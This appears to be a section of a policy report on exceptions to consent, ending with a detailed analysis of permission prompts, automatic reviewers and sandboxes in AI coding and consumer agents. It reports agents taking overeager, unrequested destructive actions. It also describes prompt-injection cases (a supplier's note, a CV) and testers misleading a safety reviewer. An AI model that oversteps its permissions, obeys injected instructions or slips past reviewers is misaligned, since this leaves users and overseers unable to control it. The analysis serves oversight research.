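British police publish unusually detailed figures on live face recognition, and their use of it has kept growing. Officers park a camera van in a busy street and compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. They don't need consent if the scanning is strictly necessary for police work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its policy left officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where to scan.

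Forces rewrote their policies, and London's Metropolitan Police publishes the watchlist size, estimated number of faces, alerts and arrests for each deployment. Police in England and Wales scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. Watchlists also grew. South Wales Police used lists of 400 to 800 people in its early trials, and by 2024 the Metropolitan Police often searched for more than 10,000 people at a time.

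In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and made 962 arrests, about one for every 3,200 faces. It reported ten false alerts. Supporters can fairly cite the arrests and the low error rate, but someone who passes the cameras three times counts as three faces, and some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway. A breakdown of each watchlist by offence would be more useful than the arrest or error figures, because it would show whether lists meant for violent offenders were filling up with people wanted for minor matters.

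Publishing the numbers has not restrained this exception. This may be because the police decide when to use it, without the outside approval that the EU's AI Act requires, and because they can use the numbers to justify it.

### Research on patients who cannot answer

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule, 21 CFR 50.24, that lets researchers test emergency treatments on people who can't consent, such as someone whose heart has stopped. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the tested treatment must have a prospect of helping that patient. There must also be too little time to reach a relative who could decide before treatment has to start, and the trial must be impracticable without the exception.

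The FDA must also authorise the trial under a separate application, and an ethics board must approve it with the agreement of a doctor who has no other part in it. The researchers must consult the communities where the trial will take place, publicise it before and after, and appoint an independent committee to monitor the results. They must tell the patient or a relative about the trial as soon as they can, and either may end the patient's participation.

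Researchers have started only a few dozen trials under this rule in thirty years, partly because few studies meet its conditions. A researcher studying back pain, for example, can ask the patients for consent. The low number therefore doesn't prove that the approvals keep the exception narrow. The approvals do change the calculation in the cost model, because a researcher can't claim the exception by writing a quick memo or reusing an old one. The number of trials also understates the number of people affected, since one trial can enrol thousands.

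These conditions still left room for dispute. In the mid-2000s, ambulance crews gave bleeding patients the blood substitute PolyHeme in a trial under the rule. The trial fitted the rule in the ambulances, which carried no blood. But it continued for up to twelve hours in hospital, where ethicists objected that donated blood was available and was a satisfactory treatment. Because the researchers had to describe the whole plan in advance, critics could identify the point at which they thought the exception stopped applying.

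### What brought use down

| Exception | Check before use | Who decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency access to patient records | A reason, often ready-made | The clinician | Routine use |
| FBI exigent letters | None that worked | The agent | Ended after a ban |
| FBI searches, 2019 to mid-2021 | A reason, often from a menu | The agent | Widespread violations |
| FBI searches since mid-2021 | Opt-in, a written reason, later a lawyer's approval | The agent, then an FBI lawyer | Recorded searches fell 94% from 2022 to 2025 |
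| Live face recognition in Britain | A written policy | The police | Scans more than doubled in a year |
| Emergency research | Several outside approvals | An ethics board and the FDA | A few dozen trials since 1996 |

Counting alone did not reduce use in any of these cases. Justice Department lawyers audited the FBI's searches while violations spread, and the court read their reports. Use fell when the FBI changed what its software did before a search. The audits were still necessary, because they identified the default setting and the batch tool as the main sources of violations. Without them, the FBI might have spent those years on more training instead of changing the software.

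The default setting probably did the most to remove accidental searches, which agents have no reason to defend. Written reasons and approval matter more for searches that agents want to make. The FBI introduced these measures so close together that nobody can separate their effects, and the Inspector General did not try to.

Some of the searches that agents stopped running may have been worthwhile. FBI and Justice Department staff told the Inspector General that they feared agents were no longer running searches that could reveal a threat, and that requests for the most sensitive searches sometimes waited weeks or months. One field office had required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every search since 2023, including searches for foreigners. Staff there did not find this very burdensome, and agents liked having a record that protected them if somebody later questioned a search.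 The FBI's logs can't show whether the fear is justified, because they don't record searches that agents decided not to run.

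## Experiments on whether people weigh what they approve

A log records that somebody approved an action, but not whether they read the request first. Researchers can test this by planting a request that a careful person would refuse and counting how many people approve it. The results matter for exceptions because an exception that replaces a prompt removes only the protection the prompt was giving.

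### Phone apps and cookie banners

Android phones used to list an app's permissions on a screen just before installation. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and other security researchers found that few users paid attention to this screen or understood it, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues recount in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). A 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent requests out of habit if the requests look like familiar small print. More encouragingly, a 2013 study found that the effect of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design.

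Most people don't answer cookie banners. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2023 study by the analytics firm Advance Metrics in which 25.4% of visitors accepted every cookie, 5.3% refused them all, and 68% closed the banner or ignored it. Only 0.4% looked at the detailed settings. Under the GDPR, ignoring a banner isn't consent, so a site with these figures has permission from only about a quarter of its visitors.

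The 5.3% who refused probably understate how many people would rather not be tracked, because refusing often takes more effort than accepting. *The Privacy Placebo* (2026) measured the effort needed to refuse in 1,327 first encounters with live banners. Refusing took more effort on phone layouts than on desktop ones, and the most for people navigating a phone layout by keyboard. Laboratory experiments are also limited because their participants are already used to clicking "accept" and many of the samples are small, according to a 2022 survey cited in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025).

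Some advertising banners have a second set of switches, for uses that companies base on legitimate interest rather than consent. These switches only let people object, so they can start in the "on" position, and someone who declines every consent request may still leave them on. *Investigating Deceptive Design in GDPR's Legitimate Interest* (Kyi et al., 2023) examines such designs. If a site puts the switches in its detailed settings and 0.4% of visitors look there, about 4,000 in every million visitors will see them.

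### One dangerous command

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the figure at 93% and blamed "approval fatigue", meaning that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%. Neither figure proves carelessness, because if one request in a hundred deserves a refusal, a user who reads every word will still approve 99%.

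The experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

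Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the commands on which the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow from those:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

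Together, the testers and the automatic reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers would have been most useful for catching commands that the reviewer missed, but they refused only 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers. Fatigue is only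 a small part of the problem, because about 83% of testers who met the command early approved it.

People were probably less careful in the test environment than they would be at work, because they risked only somebody else's practice files and not a week of their own work. Knowing that somebody was evaluating them, however, should have made them more careful. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which should have made them easier to spot than most real mistakes. For example, an agent that deletes last month's backups instead of last year's would use a command that looks ordinary.

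Planting one command per tester keeps the observations independent, but it can't show whether people learn from a bad approval. They may learn from one, at least for a while. In interviews for Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one person said that catching an AI citing a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making automatic review the default. The 75-percentage-point gap is too large to be explained by small design choices. The 89% is more open to question, and it doesn't measure how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it believable that the reviewer beats constant human approval, but points out that it would still let through 11% of the harmful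 commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

### What independent studies found

Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People may still ration their attention sensibly, since 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic's testers should have caught requests of this kind, though people who volunteer for a survey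 about permissions may care more about the subject than paid testers do.

In Yan's (2026) experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background did better than Anthropic's testers. Yan, who had no institutional sponsor, paid 113 US residents $10 each to supervise a simulated agent through one day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required eleven of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

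Some of those approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the unrequested actions, and only seven let the agent post publicly that they were travelling.

The wording of the prompts may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, while Anthropic's testers had to read a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classified 290 user reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any instruction. In 80 of the reports, the user had approved everything in advance, usually to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

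Hossain and colleagues tested how much improved prompts help. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report, and the agent asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four designs, judged 12 requests each, half of them malicious.

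| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped a great deal. Stating the consequences, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but there were so few participants that this additional improvement could be due to chance. A full log is also hard to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions.

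When unsafe requests are rare, better prompts prevent few unsafe approvals but still slow users down and lead them to refuse more legitimate requests. If ten requests in a thousand were unsafe, instead of half as in the experiment, the rates in the table imply that users with the best design would approve about 2.4 of the ten instead of 5.5. They would also refuse 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. They would probably be less attentive than the participants too, who had a reason to stay alert because half the requests they saw were malicious.

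Visible problems get people's attention much more reliably than requests for approval do. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a mistake. Participants readily noticed mistakes when the code failed its checks, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found even less suspicion when an attacker had compromised the agent, for example with a note hidden in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed the deception, although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts were sometimes more easily fooled, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to what it produced. Both studies measured whether people notice bad work, which is harder than refusing a dangerous command.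 They suggest that a user's confidence is poor evidence of real oversight.

### Whole plans and single prompts

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a larger task. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. These figures come from ordinary use, so the users had their own projects at stake. The difference makes it tempting to replace many small decisions with a few large ones.

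Part of the gap arises because plans have several steps and one bad step is enough for a user to reject the whole plan. If users objected to each step independently 3% of the time, they would reject 17% of six-step plans and 39% of plans with about 16 steps. The median plan in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an analysis of coding sessions, had six steps. At that length, the number of steps would explain less than half of the rejections.

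People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A developer who wants a blue button or a different database sends the plan back for revision. Rejecting a plan is a normal part of agreeing on the work, whereas refusing a request to list the files in a folder only slows the work down. The 39% shows that many users read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

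An approved plan also leaves much undecided. In the 2,646 sessions that had both a plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. Straying from the plan was not necessarily bad, because developers were no more likely to correct the work afterwards when it happened. But users had approved steps that the agent never took, and the agent took some steps that they had not seen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details. For example, "Clean up old customer records" may be a sensible step even if the command that carries it out deletes records from the wrong year.

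*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. Problematic actions were less common when people supervised through plans, but planning did not make people correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible. Plans therefore seem to prevent problems by giving the agent clearer directions, and users still need some other protection when the agent departs from them.

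In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the number of decisions people made but did not lead to better decisions. The 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to people more willing to approve. That can't explain the whole result, because 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead under the rules, compared with 40% when people decided every time. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

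Approving decisions in smaller groups looks more promising than approving them all at once. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. Participants finished 13.5% faster with checkpoints because an early mistake no longer forced them to start again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. This suits document edits, which the user can undo, much better than payments or emails.

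A prompt can also offer a limited permission, such as access to one folder. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people rated these prompts easier to understand and less disruptive than plain ones. But ratings are weak evidence, because Yan's participants reported equally high control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

None of these experiments was a direct test. A direct test would show the same dangerous action to two randomly assigned groups, as a step in a plan for one group and as a separate prompt for the other, and compare how many people in each group refuse it.

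### What weak prompts mean for exceptions

Suppose an agent asks for approval 10,000 times and ten of the requests are dangerous. If users catch 13.6% of those, they stop one or two. At eight seconds per request, reviewing all 10,000 takes about 22 hours. If the requests are to read files in a project folder, the user could reasonably prefer an exception. If one of the ten would delete a company's customer database, the review is worth 22 hours, although the company would do better to find a check that catches more.

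Removing harmless prompts might also help people judge the remaining ones. If fatigue explains why the share of dangerous commands that users catch falls from 17% to 5% over a long session, an exception for routine actions could more than triple the share they catch late in the session. They would still approve about five out of six. Exceptions can therefore save users' attention, but dangerous actions need another safeguard whether or not the agent asks first.

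Solove's doubts about consent apply to these prompts too. Reflexive approval also makes the exception share misleadingly low. If a user approves 900 actions without reading the prompts and another 100 run under exceptions, the share is only 10%, although the user has weighed none of the 1,000 actions.

The experiments help much less in choosing which prompts to drop. Anthropic did not publish catch rates by type of command. Yan published approvals for each action, and the people who decided every time refused public posts far more often than phone calls. This suggests that asking about posts is worth the interruption. But when people rarely refuse an action, it may be because the action is harmless or because they don't understand it, and only the first is a reason to stop asking.

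## Exceptions in AI agent permission systems

Companies that make AI agents have already had to decide which permission prompts to drop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a well-documented example. It puts every action through a fixed sequence of checks. Suppose a developer asks it to fix an online shop's checkout page. The agent reads some files, edits one, runs the shop's tests and uploads the fix to the team's shared copy of the code. It then tries to delete old order records that seem to be causing the fault.

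### How Claude Code decides whether to ask

Anthropic's documentation gives the order of the checks in a session with automatic review:

1. Claude Code looks for a standing rule that covers the action. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule sends the user a permission prompt, and an allow-rule lets it run.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in the project folder.
3. Nearly everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to the automatic reviewer.
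4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The agent could therefore read and edit the shop's files without review, and run the tests if the developer had an allow-rule for them. The upload and the deletion would go to the reviewer, which ought to stop the deletion because the developer asked only for a working page. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most commands, web requests and file edits, including edits in the project folder. A bypass mode drops almost all checks, but deny rules still apply.

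If several rules match, a deny rule overrides an ask rule and an ask rule overrides an allow rule, however specific each one is. According to Anthropic, an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. The system treats a few dangerous actions more strictly than this order would. For example, no allow rule can approve a command that would wipe the user's home folder, and changes to protected files, such as the agent's own settings, go to the reviewer even if an allow rule covers them.

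Anthropic's configuration guide explains how the reviewer ranks its rules. Hard denies block an action whatever the user has said in the conversation, and the built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders. Soft denies block destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A listed exception can override a soft deny, and so can the user, but only by asking for that exact action. For example, the user would have to say "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". The permission normally covers one action, so the reviewer would block the next force-push.

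A user can still leave automatic review and approve a hard-denied action personally, so a hard deny limits only what the model may approve. An employer that wants a firmer ban can add a deny rule that no individual can override to the settings it manages for all staff. A developer can, however, cancel an employer's soft deny with a personal exception.

A sandbox restricts which files and websites a command can reach, whether or not anyone approved it. In Claude Code, the sandbox works separately from the reviewer, and a sandboxed command starts with no network access. The agent lists the sites the command needs, the reviewer considers them together with the command, and an approval opens those sites for that command only. Standing rules are less reliable because they match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary and recommends the sandbox for limits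 that must hold.

### What the reviewer sees

The automatic reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer sees a job number that the user never mentioned.

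Each action first gets a quick yes or no from a model told to block when in doubt. In Anthropic's tests, that step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second review of the blocked actions cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of real overeager actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic tested only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate after both steps could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

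### Codex, ChatGPT and Dots

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on the sandbox. It works freely inside the project folder, normally without network access, and asks when it needs to go further. Users can send those requests to a reviewer agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing who reviews the requests but not the sandbox. Requests to operate other apps on the computer still go to the user.

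*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The auto-reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the blocked cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

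These numbers give a rough exception share, meaning the share of actions that run without a person's specific approval. It would have been 92.8% if a person had approved all 720 requests by hand, and it is at least 99.97% with the reviewer. Most of both figures comes from actions inside the sandbox, whose limits don't depend on a model's judgement, so the important change is in the 720 actions that left it.

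OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about the default setting. Its guide to permission modes recommends having the agent ask for approval on most tasks, and OpenAI says users of the desktop app must enable automatic review in the settings before they can select it. But for its own staff, OpenAI turns automatic review on, requires the sandbox, and limits network access to expected destinations unless someone approves a new one.

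Dots, the consumer agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, have a wider reach. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). When the user isn't giving it work, a Dot searches the connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools. One tester's Dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a Dot may do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

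Purchases have the strictest rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, with no exception for small ones. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The scan proves who approved the purchase but not that they looked at the total. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so the rule may become less strict.

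ChatGPT's settings for connected apps are looser. A user can choose "always ask", or let ChatGPT read, take "low-risk" actions, or in some apps take every supported action without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email and making a purchase among the actions that may need additional review. "Low-risk" is as vague as "serious threat" in a privacy statute, and OpenAI, which benefits from a smooth product, also interprets the term. For shared agents that companies build for their staff, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes human approval as the default for any action that changes something, but the agent's author can alter that default.

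| System | What runs without review | Who decides on the rest | Starting setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading, edits in the project folder, anything under a narrow allow-rule | The reviewer, then the user after repeated blocks | Automatic review |
| Codex | Work inside the sandbox | The user, or a reviewer if the user chooses it | Ask the user |
| Purchases by Dots | Nothing | The user, with a security check | Ask the user |

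Futurism reported that Operator, OpenAI's 2025 web-browsing agent, was supposed to ask the user before it submitted an order or sent an email. The rule still applies to orders in ChatGPT Wallet, but for email it now depends on the user's settings.

### Half the users had written a standing rule

Permission prompts can create exceptions. When Claude Code asks whether it may run a command, the answers can include "yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow-rule for every future session in that project. That rule has no expiry date, whereas an approval to edit files without asking lapses when the session ends.

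In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed everything run through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. A developer who allows Python so that the agent can run tests has also allowed any program the agent writes in Python.

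If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they refer only to people with rules, about 24% of active users had a very broad rule. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox.

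The share with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that pace it would have passed 60% by the end of the summer. Separately, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

This is the clearest record of growing exceptions in any of the permission systems, and the cost model explains it well. Participants in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each decision, so a rule that takes a minute to write saves time after eight prompts. Nothing reminds the user to delete it later. Users widened the exceptions themselves, one project at a time, without the agent's maker having to widen any.

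The figures are counts of people, though, so they don't measure the exception share, which is a share of actions. A developer might use a Python rule twice a month or two thousand times. Part of the growth may also come from long-standing users gradually adding rules rather than from people becoming less careful. Anthropic published the numbers to support a change in its product, but it had little reason to exaggerate how many of its customers had switched off its safeguards.

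### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic presented automatic review in March 2026 as a safer choice for people who were skipping permission prompts altogether. It said the reviewer was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. Automatic review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week on the same three plans. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. Organisations with a special configuration for US health data still start in manual mode.

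Automatic review tightened the rules for many users. Claude Code suspends the broadest allow-rules while it is on, so if a developer had allowed all Python commands, a model now checks them. Narrow rules, such as one allowing a single test command, stay in force, though an employer can choose to send nearly all shell commands to the model for review.

The new default was least likely to affect the people with the fewest safeguards. Anyone who had already set a different default, including bypass mode, kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. The people it moved had left the setting alone and had been answering prompts. Some of them had very broad rules and gained protection. Those who read their prompts carefully lost a check that worked, unless they changed the setting back.

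The reviewer's list of blocked actions has both gained and lost entries. In March it had more than twenty rules, and the current documentation lists more than forty kinds of blocked action, including printing a password into the conversation and disabling a security test. In March the reviewer also blocked uploads straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone else works from, but it now allows them by default, while still checking what each upload contains. Users who want to approve uploads themselves have to add an ask rule.

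Claude Code also helps people write exceptions. If the reviewer has blocked several actions and the user hasn't described their trusted systems, it offers to draft a list from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions. The user must accept or reject the whole draft, but can edit it afterwards. This list is better informed than one written from memory and will contain fewer careless entries like "allow everything". But drafting it this way uses what the agent has been doing as evidence of what it should be free to do, which is how function creep usually starts.

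### Is automatic review safer?

Anthropic's case for automatic review rests partly on the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands and the testers refused 13.6%. At those rates, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions under automatic review to do as much damage as it would under manual approval. Agents work longer when nobody interrupts them, but probably not eight times longer. Automatic review would be no safer for a user who would catch nine in ten dangerous commands.

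Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged sessions with automatic review.

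Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flag each kind of session, which weakens that comparison. If they flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 automatic ones, the flagged sessions would include 63 harmful manual ones and 72 harmful automatic ones. Users also had to choose automatic review in those months, and those who did may have been doing different work from those who didn't.

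Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried to hijack several Claude models under automatic review by planting hostile instructions in web pages or files. None of its 720 attempts against each model succeeded. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly as well without a reviewer, with 0.09% of attacks succeeding, so the test shows how well the models resist but reveals little about the reviewer. OpenAI's results are better evidence that a reviewer helps. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

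The payroll company Gusto found that the reviewer had blocked something in about 10% of the company's sessions, which Anthropic cites as a sign that the reviewer is useful. Mistaken blocks alone could produce that rate. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

Willison accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" all day, but he objects to relying on it, especially against hijacking, and wants more independent tests. He doubts that any reviewer could catch a malicious software package presented as a routine part of a task. He would rather rely first on a sandbox that keeps agents from reaching data or tools that could do harm.

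Neither company claims that its reviewer is a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Willison's criticism and Anthropic's evidence are therefore fairly compatible. The reviewer is a good replacement for inattentive clicking, but it is a poor reason to give an agent access it doesn't need. The default is harder to defend for the minority of users who were paying attention, and Anthropic could easily have added a prompt before the switch that let them keep manual approval.

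### Does a model's approval count as consent?

A safer decision isn't necessarily the user's decision. When the reviewer lets an agent run a harmless command, nobody has agreed to it. The reviewer has applied an exception to consent, whose stated condition is that a model classifies the action as acceptable.

When the user has already asked for an action, the reviewer only confirms that consent exists. If a developer types "force-push this branch" and the reviewer lets the agent do it, the consent is the developer's own. Most of the failures that Anthropic examined from its March tests came from this part of the reviewer's work. The reviewer usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said covered it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite history, or one earlier approval as permission for a similar action.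 The GDPR's requirement of specific consent is meant to prevent these errors.

Like adding an allow-rule, choosing automatic review after reading about it resembles giving consent in advance. The resemblance is much weaker for someone whose sessions began in that mode after an update and a notice, because leaving a default unchanged isn't consent under the GDPR.

Anthropic lets a model reviewer decide whether an action is safe but reserves certain agreements for a person. Tools can mark a step as needing the user, and Claude Code then sends it directly to the user, even when an allow-rule matches. According to the documentation, this keeps the reviewer from approving any "consent step". However, the tool's developer has to mark the step, so an unmarked agreement goes through the ordinary permission sequence.

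Many approvals of the old prompts were also a weak form of consent, and an openly acknowledged exception may be better than an approval given by reflex. That is a reason to record the reviewer's approvals as exceptions. A company that logged all 713 approvals in OpenAI's snapshot as user consent would report that it had asked users about everything outside the sandbox, when it had asked them about only three things.

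### People whose messages an agent reads

Users can agree only for themselves. Suppose a woman connects an always-on agent to a mailbox that holds ten years of messages from 800 people. She has agreed once, without the consent of any of the senders. If the agent reads in the background, even she sees no prompt when it opens a friend's message about his cancer.

Permission settings treat reading as the mildest thing an agent can do because it changes nothing for the user, but it intrudes on the friend whose messages are read. The woman's exception share might look modest when measured by actions, since the agent asks before sending or buying, but it is 99.9% when measured by people, because 800 of the 801 people whose messages the agent reads never consented.

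Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, written about an earlier OpenAI agent, asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when the agent looks through the user's email and calendar. OpenAI's European privacy policy answers part of that question. If a user connects their contacts, the company identifies which of them use its services and tells the user if others join later. If a relative connects their contacts, OpenAI may therefore hold the details of someone who has chosen not to use ChatGPT.

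Claude Code's reviewer does protect outsiders when the agent sends data out. For instance, it blocks the agent from putting a customer's email address into a bug report unless the user has named both that detail and the recipient. This is a sensible limit on careless leaks, but the user can lift it and the customer has no say.

Businesses have more power than individuals to refuse AI agents. Steele notes that some retailers and service providers ban them from their platforms. The friend with cancer can't ban the agent from someone else's mailbox, and he probably doesn't know it is there.

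### Laws and standards that apply to agents

The GDPR and China's PIPL predate today's agents and don't mention permission prompts, but both can apply to the companies that run agents. In the EU, the household exclusion may cover the woman with the mailbox, but not a company that processes her messages for its own purposes. That company needs a legal basis under Article 6 to process the 800 correspondents' data. They haven't consented and have no contract with the company, so legitimate interest is the likely choice. The Council's Article 88bis would support that choice because it covers operating AI as well as training it.

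Messages about health are a harder case. The friend's message falls under the ban in Article 9, and he has neither given explicit consent nor made the news public. The Council's new exception would allow sensitive data only as an incidental residue, which fits a stray sentence in a training set better than a mailbox that an agent reads every day. If regulators applied Article 9 strictly, they could find many email agents unlawful, and it would also be doubtful whether email providers may scan messages for spam.

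The EU's AI Act comes closer to the question of who approves an action. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but an ordinary coding or shopping agent usually isn't. The duty to reverse would also be hard to meet for an agent that sends email, so a person can most usefully step in before such actions.

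China's PIPL is stricter as written because it has no general balancing clause. A Chinese company whose agent reads the mailbox could rely on its contract with the woman for her own data, but none of the six alternatives to consent clearly fits her correspondents. The company would have to either ask 800 people for consent or argue that it only acts on her instructions. In the United States, the rules depend heavily on the state and the type of data. If an agent sorted an Illinois user's holiday photos by scanning faces, BIPA could require its maker to get a written release from everyone in them, but it would not apply to the agent reading the same people's letters.

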